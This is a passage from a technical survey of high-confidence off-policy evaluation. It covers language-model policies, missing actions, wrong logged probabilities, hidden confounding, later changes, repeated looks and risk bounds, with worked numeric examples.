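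Zhao and colleagues prove a guarantee in which the error and the failure probability both shrink as histories get longer, even if the number of histories is fixed. They assume that the effect of the starting state fades quickly, which rules out permanent differences between patients, such as some never responding. They also assume that the value function is a sum of smooth functions of single variables, only a few of which matter. The failure probability falls as a power of the total number of transitions, but the exponent is unspecified, so the team can't set the probability to 5%. Longer histories also can't compensate for relevant actions that the behaviour policy rarely takes or relevant states that it rarely reaches.

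The earlier condition is sufficient but not necessary. The comparison therefore shows a limit of that guarantee, and the earlier estimator may perform better than the guarantee implies.

### Language models as policies

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a single response can involve hundreds of decisions. *OTROPE* (2026) notes that small differences between two models accumulate over these tokens until the overlap is weak, and that commercial models often don't reveal the probabilities. Suppose one model chooses between two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.5 at every step, and another with 0.57 and 0.43. The second moment of the weight is only 1.02 per token, but after 500 tokens it is about 16,000. Training systems often clip or truncate such weights and accept the resulting bias, according to *Stable Asynchrony* (2026).

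Weights based on whole responses instead of tokens can have the same problem. A best-of-$N$ system draws $N$ responses and returns the one with the highest score. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) estimates the quality of such systems from stored responses, using weights that depend on a response's rank. On a set of 3,973 mathematics problems, the effective sample size was about 25 for systems that draw 256 responses. With 512 responses, it dropped to about 10, and 99.5% of the problems had a weight of zero.

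A team can shorten the horizon by evaluating coarser decisions. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) evaluates only the choice of tool and style in each turn of a conversation. It caps the weights at 50, which affected at most 0.29% of them. But it treats each turn as a separate decision, so it leaves out how changing one turn would alter the rest of the conversation, and it does not claim an unbiased estimate of long-run value.

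As *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) explains, a team can often run a new language model on logged prompts without showing the responses to any user. Most other kinds of policy don't allow this. The team then needs no importance weights, but it has no user ratings for the new responses, so it has to score them with an automatic judge calibrated on rated examples. That calibration may not hold for the new model. For instance, if the judge overrates flattering responses, a more flattering model can rank first without being better.

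## When does a valid-looking bound fail to protect?

The failure probability $\delta$ covers only the risk of an unlucky draw of records. It does not cover wrongly logged probabilities, hidden influences on past actions, or changes after the log ends. The formula still produces a number in these cases, and a larger log only narrows the margin around the wrong value. An error that lowers the bound may cause the team to miss an improvement, while one that raises it may lead them to deploy a worse policy.

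### Actions missing from the log

Let $U(x)$ be the set of actions that the behaviour policy never takes in context $x$. The weighted rewards leave out whatever the target policy would earn from those actions:

$$\mathbb{E}[WR]=v(\pi)-\mathbb{E}_X\Big[\sum_{a\in U(X)}\pi(a\mid X)\,r(X,a)\Big]\le v(\pi).$$

The inequality holds because rewards are not negative, and it keeps the earlier lower bounds valid when overlap is missing. Thomas and colleagues prove the same result for histories with many decisions.

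The proof fails if rewards can be negative, because weighting treats an action missing from the log as if it earned 0. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, give an example with rewards between −1 and 0, so 0 is the best possible reward. A good policy has value −0.1 and a bad one −0.7. If the bad policy takes missing actions 65% of the time and each would earn −1, its estimate converges to −0.7 + 0.65 = −0.05, which ranks it above the good policy however large the log is.

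Adding 1 to every reward before weighting solves this problem. A missing action then counts as the worst outcome instead of the best, and the bad policy's estimate becomes 0.3, which is −0.7 on the original scale.

The average weight shows how much is missing. Write $D$ for the probability that the target policy takes a missing action, which Sachdeva and colleagues call the support divergence. The weights average $1-D$ in expectation, and with rewards between 0 and 1,

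$$\mathbb{E}[WR]\le v(\pi)\le\mathbb{E}[WR]+D.$$

In the earlier log where phone visitors never saw advertisement B, $D$ is 0.8, so even an infinite log would only narrow the value to between 0.02 and 0.82.

Other estimators lack this protection. The self-normalised estimate converges to 0.10 in that log. If nobody ever clicked B, the true value would be 0.02, so the estimate would be five times the true value. A doubly robust estimate uses predicted rewards for the missing actions, so it is too high whenever the model overestimates those rewards.

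A valid lower bound can still lead to a poor choice, because it counts no reward for actions missing from the log, even good ones. Sachdeva and colleagues compare three remedies. A team can forbid the missing actions, even where they are best. It can extrapolate their rewards from similar actions, but the predictions may be too optimistic. Or it can consider only policies with a small $D$, an approach they found particularly effective and convenient.

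### Wrong action probabilities

Suppose the target policy always takes an action that earns a reward 30% of the time, while the current policy earns 0.4 on average. The behaviour policy took that action with probability 0.02, but a software error recorded this probability as 0.01. A log of 100,000 records contains the action about 2,000 times, with about 600 successes.

| | Correct probability | Recorded probability |
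|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Weight | 50 | 100 |
| Estimate | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Empirical Bernstein lower bound at $\delta=0.05$ | 0.26 | 0.53 |

Recording a logged action's probability as 0.02 instead of 0.04 doubles the estimate and the bound, so the team deploys a worse policy with apparent confidence. The opposite error would halve both and could only make the team too cautious.

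This mistake shows up in the average weight, which is about 2 instead of 1. So do some errors that average out in the probabilities themselves. If the true probability is 0.02 and the log records 0.01 half the time and 0.03 otherwise, the recorded probability is right on average. But the weights are multiplied by 2 or by 2/3, so the average weight and the estimate are both a third too high.

If a team knows that every recorded probability is at least $1/\kappa$ of the true one, it can correct the lower bound by dividing it by $\kappa$. This works because each weight is at most $\kappa$ times its correct value, so with non-negative rewards the estimate averages at most $\kappa v$. In the example, dividing by $\kappa=2$ brings the bound from 0.53 back to 0.26.

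Choosing a different estimator is a weaker remedy. The log-sum-exponential estimator of Behnamnia and colleagues is meant partly for such logs. With $\lambda=0.1$ in the formula given earlier (−0.1 in their notation, which has the opposite sign), it gives 0.06 in this example for either recorded probability, which is robust but far below the true value of 0.3. With $\lambda=0.001$, it gives 0.29 for the correct probability and 0.57 for the wrong one, so it is accurate only if the recorded probability is correct.

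The safest source for an action's probability is the software that drew the action, provided it recorded the probability it used. *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation* (Chandak, Shankar and Thomas, 2021) states that its methods are not applicable where a team needs hard guarantees but has only estimated probabilities.

### Unrecorded reasons for past actions

Estimated probabilities can be wrong even with unlimited data. The log is confounded if something unrecorded influenced both the action and the outcome. Suppose half of a clinic's patients are frail. Its clinicians can see which ones are frail and treat them less often, but the records do not show frailty.

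| Patients | Chance of treatment | Recovery if treated | Recovery if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Frail | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Treatment harms both groups. The clinicians' policy has a value of 0.65, and treating everyone would lower it to 0.60. The records show only that clinicians treat 40% of patients, so every treated patient gets weight 2.5. Because 70% of the treated patients recovered, the estimate for treating everyone converges to 0.70. The average weight is 1, as it would be if the weights were correct, and nothing else in the records reveals the error.

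Hidden confounding can also make an estimate too low. In a simulation of engine replacement by Rawat, a hidden engine grade influenced both maintenance decisions and wear. Ignoring it lowered the estimated value of a policy from 5.34 to about 4.74. Recording the grade and adjusting for it removed nearly all of the bias.

Without the missing variable, a team can still ask how strong its influence would have to be to change the decision. Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, use a standard model for this. Let $u$ be the unrecorded factor. The model assumes that knowing $u$ would change the odds of an action by at most a factor $\Gamma\ge1$:

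$$\frac1\Gamma\le\frac{\pi_b(a\mid x)}{1-\pi_b(a\mid x)}\cdot\frac{1-\pi_b(a\mid x,u)}{\pi_b(a\mid x,u)}\le\Gamma.$$

With $\Gamma=1$ there is no confounding. For a larger $\Gamma$, they find the lowest average reward $r^-(x,a)$ compatible with the records, and then average it over the target policy:

$$v^-(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_X\Big[\sum_a\pi(a\mid X)\,r^-(X,a)\Big].$$

This limit is sharp, meaning that no higher one is valid under the same assumption. In the clinic example with $\Gamma=2$, a treated patient's correct weight could be anywhere between 1.75 and 4. The worst case gives weight 4 to every treated patient who did not recover. These are the limits for treating everyone, ignoring sampling error:

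| $\Gamma$ | Lowest possible value | Highest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 1.2 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 1.5 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| 2.67 | 0.44 | 0.81 |

The lowest value drops below the clinicians' 0.65 at $\Gamma\approx1.28$, so even mild confounding could reverse the recommendation. The actual confounding in this example corresponds to $\Gamma\approx2.67$.

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends trusting an estimate when this range is narrow and collecting better data when it is wide. A deployment decision depends more on whether the whole range lies above the current policy's value. $\Gamma$ cannot be determined from the log, so it has to come from knowledge of the field or a rule of thumb. A range computed from a real log also needs a margin for sampling error, and the efficiency that Hess and colleagues prove for their estimator is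 a large-sample property.

Confounding is worse when a policy makes many decisions. If each of 20 weights may be wrong by a factor of 1.2, their product may be wrong by a factor of 38. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati et al., 2020) therefore studies cases where hidden factors influence only one decision. In sepsis treatment, for example, an unrecorded illness may affect whether a patient gets antibiotics on arrival, while later treatment follows a protocol based on recorded measurements.

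Rawat reports that in their simulated examples, the preferred policy stayed ahead up to a $\Gamma$ above 5 when one decision was confounded. When every decision could be confounded, the bounds became uninformative at a $\Gamma$ of around 1.5. *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) studies an intermediate case, in which a new, independent hidden factor affects each decision. It also examines how quickly the worst case deteriorates as the assumed confounding increases.

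Confounding can affect automated decisions as well as human ones. Namkoong and colleagues point out that automated policies at technology companies also depend on features that nobody logs. Randomisation with recorded probabilities rules out such confounding, since the random draw cannot depend on anything hidden.

### Changes after the log ends

Every bound so far describes how a policy would perform under the conditions that produced the log. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas and colleagues warn that their guarantees are only approximate if the processes that generate contexts and rewards change. They add that companies often retrain advertising policies daily for this reason.

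This error can easily exceed the error from a normal approximation, as they also note. In the marketing test with 5 million histories, the lower bound for the new policy was 0.0803, and the old policy earned 0.0765. If clicks under the new policy later fell by 5%, the guaranteed improvement would disappear. An approximate interval that failed in 6% of logs instead of 5% would matter much less.

A change in the mix of visitors can change which policy is better, even if nobody behaves differently. Suppose a new policy gains 0.12 clicks per visit on phones and loses 0.06 on desktops. If phones make up 60% of visits in the log, the average gain is 0.048 clicks per visit. If their share later falls to 30%, the policy loses an average of 0.006 clicks per visit.

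If the team knows the future mix, it can correct for this by multiplying each phone record's weight by 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 and each desktop record's weight by 0.7/0.4 = 1.75, then computing the bound as before. Rawat lists such reweighting as a partial remedy and treats unmeasured changes as an open problem. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) studies the harder case where the deployment setting differs and the log is also confounded.

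A team can account for changes in behaviour by subtracting an allowance $\eta$ from the bound $L$. If no action's average reward falls by more than $\eta$ in any context, the value falls by at most $\eta$, so $L-\eta$ is still a valid lower bound. The team has to choose $\eta$ by judgement or from the changes seen in earlier periods. Collecting data for longer does not reduce it. Doubling the period narrows the random margin by about 29%, but it also makes the oldest records twice as old.

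### Repeated looks

In the marketing test, Thomas and colleagues computed the bound with 2, 5 and 6 million histories. Each bound had a failure probability of at most 5%, so by the union bound the probability that at least one was false could be as high as 15%. The actual probability was probably much lower, because the three logs overlap. Empirical Bernstein bounds, unlike t-based intervals, are also so cautious in large samples that the probability of at least one false bound in three would be only about 1%.

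If a team plans three looks, it can use $\delta/3$ for each. At $\delta=0.05$, this widens the main term of the empirical Bernstein margin by 14%. If the team does not know how many looks it will need, it can use $\delta/(k(k+1))$ for look number $k$. The allowances are then $\delta/2$, $\delta/6$, $\delta/12$ and so on, and their sum never exceeds $\delta$. Looks that led to no decision also count. With a confidence sequence, the team can look after every record.

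### A bound on the wrong quantity

A bound on the average reward can hold even when the new policy harms a small group. Suppose the policy lowers the average reward from 0.50 to 0.10 for the 5% of visitors who use screen readers, but the other 95% gain enough to raise the overall average from 0.50 to 0.53. A team can compute a separate bound for the screen-reader group, but the main term of its margin is about 4.5 times as large because the group has only a twentieth of the records. The team also has to divide $\delta$ among all the groups it checks.

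The average also reveals little about severe outcomes. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and their average is at least $L$, Markov's inequality applied to $1-G$ limits the probability that a return $G$ is $t$ or less:

$$P(G\le t)\le\frac{1-L}{1-t}.$$

An average of at least 0.9 is therefore compatible with the worst possible outcome in 10% of histories.

Chandak and colleagues bound the variance of the target policy's returns, which measures how much outcomes would differ from one history to the next. This is not the variance of the weighted returns. For the rare action that pays 1 half the time, the rewards have a variance of 0.25, while the weighted rewards have a variance of about 500. The method uses

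$$\mathrm{Var}_\pi(G)=\mathbb{E}[WG^2]-\big(\mathbb{E}[WG]\big)^2 .$$

Any method for bounding the average return also works for the average of $G^2$. To bound the variance from above, the team takes an upper limit on the average of $G^2$ and subtracts the square of a non-negative lower limit on the average return, using half of $\delta$ for each limit. If these limits are 0.50 and 0.60, the variance is at most 0.50 − 0.60² = 0.14.

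The upper limit needs care because $WG^2$ has a long upper tail. Chandak and colleagues instead weight $G^2-1$, which is never positive, and add 1 at the end. This moves the long tail to the lower side, where it is harmless, as reversing the reward did for complaints.

In tests on simulated diabetes treatment, recommendations and a gridworld, with 100 trials of each, the guaranteed bounds held at the required rate but could be wide. Bootstrap bounds were tighter but sometimes failed more often than allowed.

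Even a variance bound does little to limit how often returns are disastrously low. If the average return is at least 0.60 and the variance is at most 0.14, Cantelli's inequality allows a return of 0.1 or less in up to 36% of histories. The bound on the average alone would allow up to 44%.

Bounding the chance of a severe outcome directly is better. The team can replace each history's return with 1 if no severe outcome occurred and 0 if one did. A lower bound on the weighted average then gives an upper bound on the chance of a severe outcome. This bound is valid even without overlap, but random variation in the weights makes it imprecise. If the weights are 0 or 2 with equal probability, the team would need millions of records to show that severe outcomes occur in less than 0.1% of histories.

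With overlap and a known largest weight $b$, far fewer records may be enough. The target policy's chance of a severe outcome is at most $b$ times the behaviour policy's. If $n$ histories contain no severe outcome, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$P_\pi(\text{severe})\le\frac{b\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

With $b=2$ and $\delta=0.05$, about 6,000 histories are enough to establish the same 0.1%. With $b=1{,}000$, it takes about 3 million.

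A team that also cares how bad the bad outcomes are can bound the conditional value at risk, which is the average return in the worst fraction $\alpha$ of histories. Choose a level $c$ in advance and let $L_c$ be a lower bound on the average of $\min\{G,c\}$ under the target policy. On average, returns fall short of $c$ by at most $c-L_c$. Even if the entire shortfall occurs in the worst fraction $\alpha$,

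$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\ge c-\frac{c-L_c}{\alpha}.$$

For $c=0.5$, $L_c=0.49$ and $\alpha=0.05$, the worst 5% of histories average at least 0.3. This bound multiplies any error in $L_c$ by 20, so it requires a much larger log than a bound on the overall average does.

### What to report with a bound

A lower bound is hard to judge without its conditions, so a team should report at least the five items below. The example entries describe an imaginary test of an advertising policy.

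| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Failure probability | 0.05 in total, divided equally among the looks |
| Number of looks | three, planned before the first, including those that led to no decision |
| Source of the probabilities | recorded by the software that drew each advertisement; average weight 1.00 ± 0.01 |
| Overlap | every advertisement had a probability of at least 0.05; largest weight 20 |
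| Data period | 1 March to 14 April, with launch planned for May; no allowance for seasonal change |

If the team estimated the probabilities afterwards, it should also report the $\Gamma$ at which the decision would change. The report should name the reward and the population, since a bound on clicks from all visitors does not cover complaints or a particular group. If the team used the same log to choose the policy, it should state which correction it applied.
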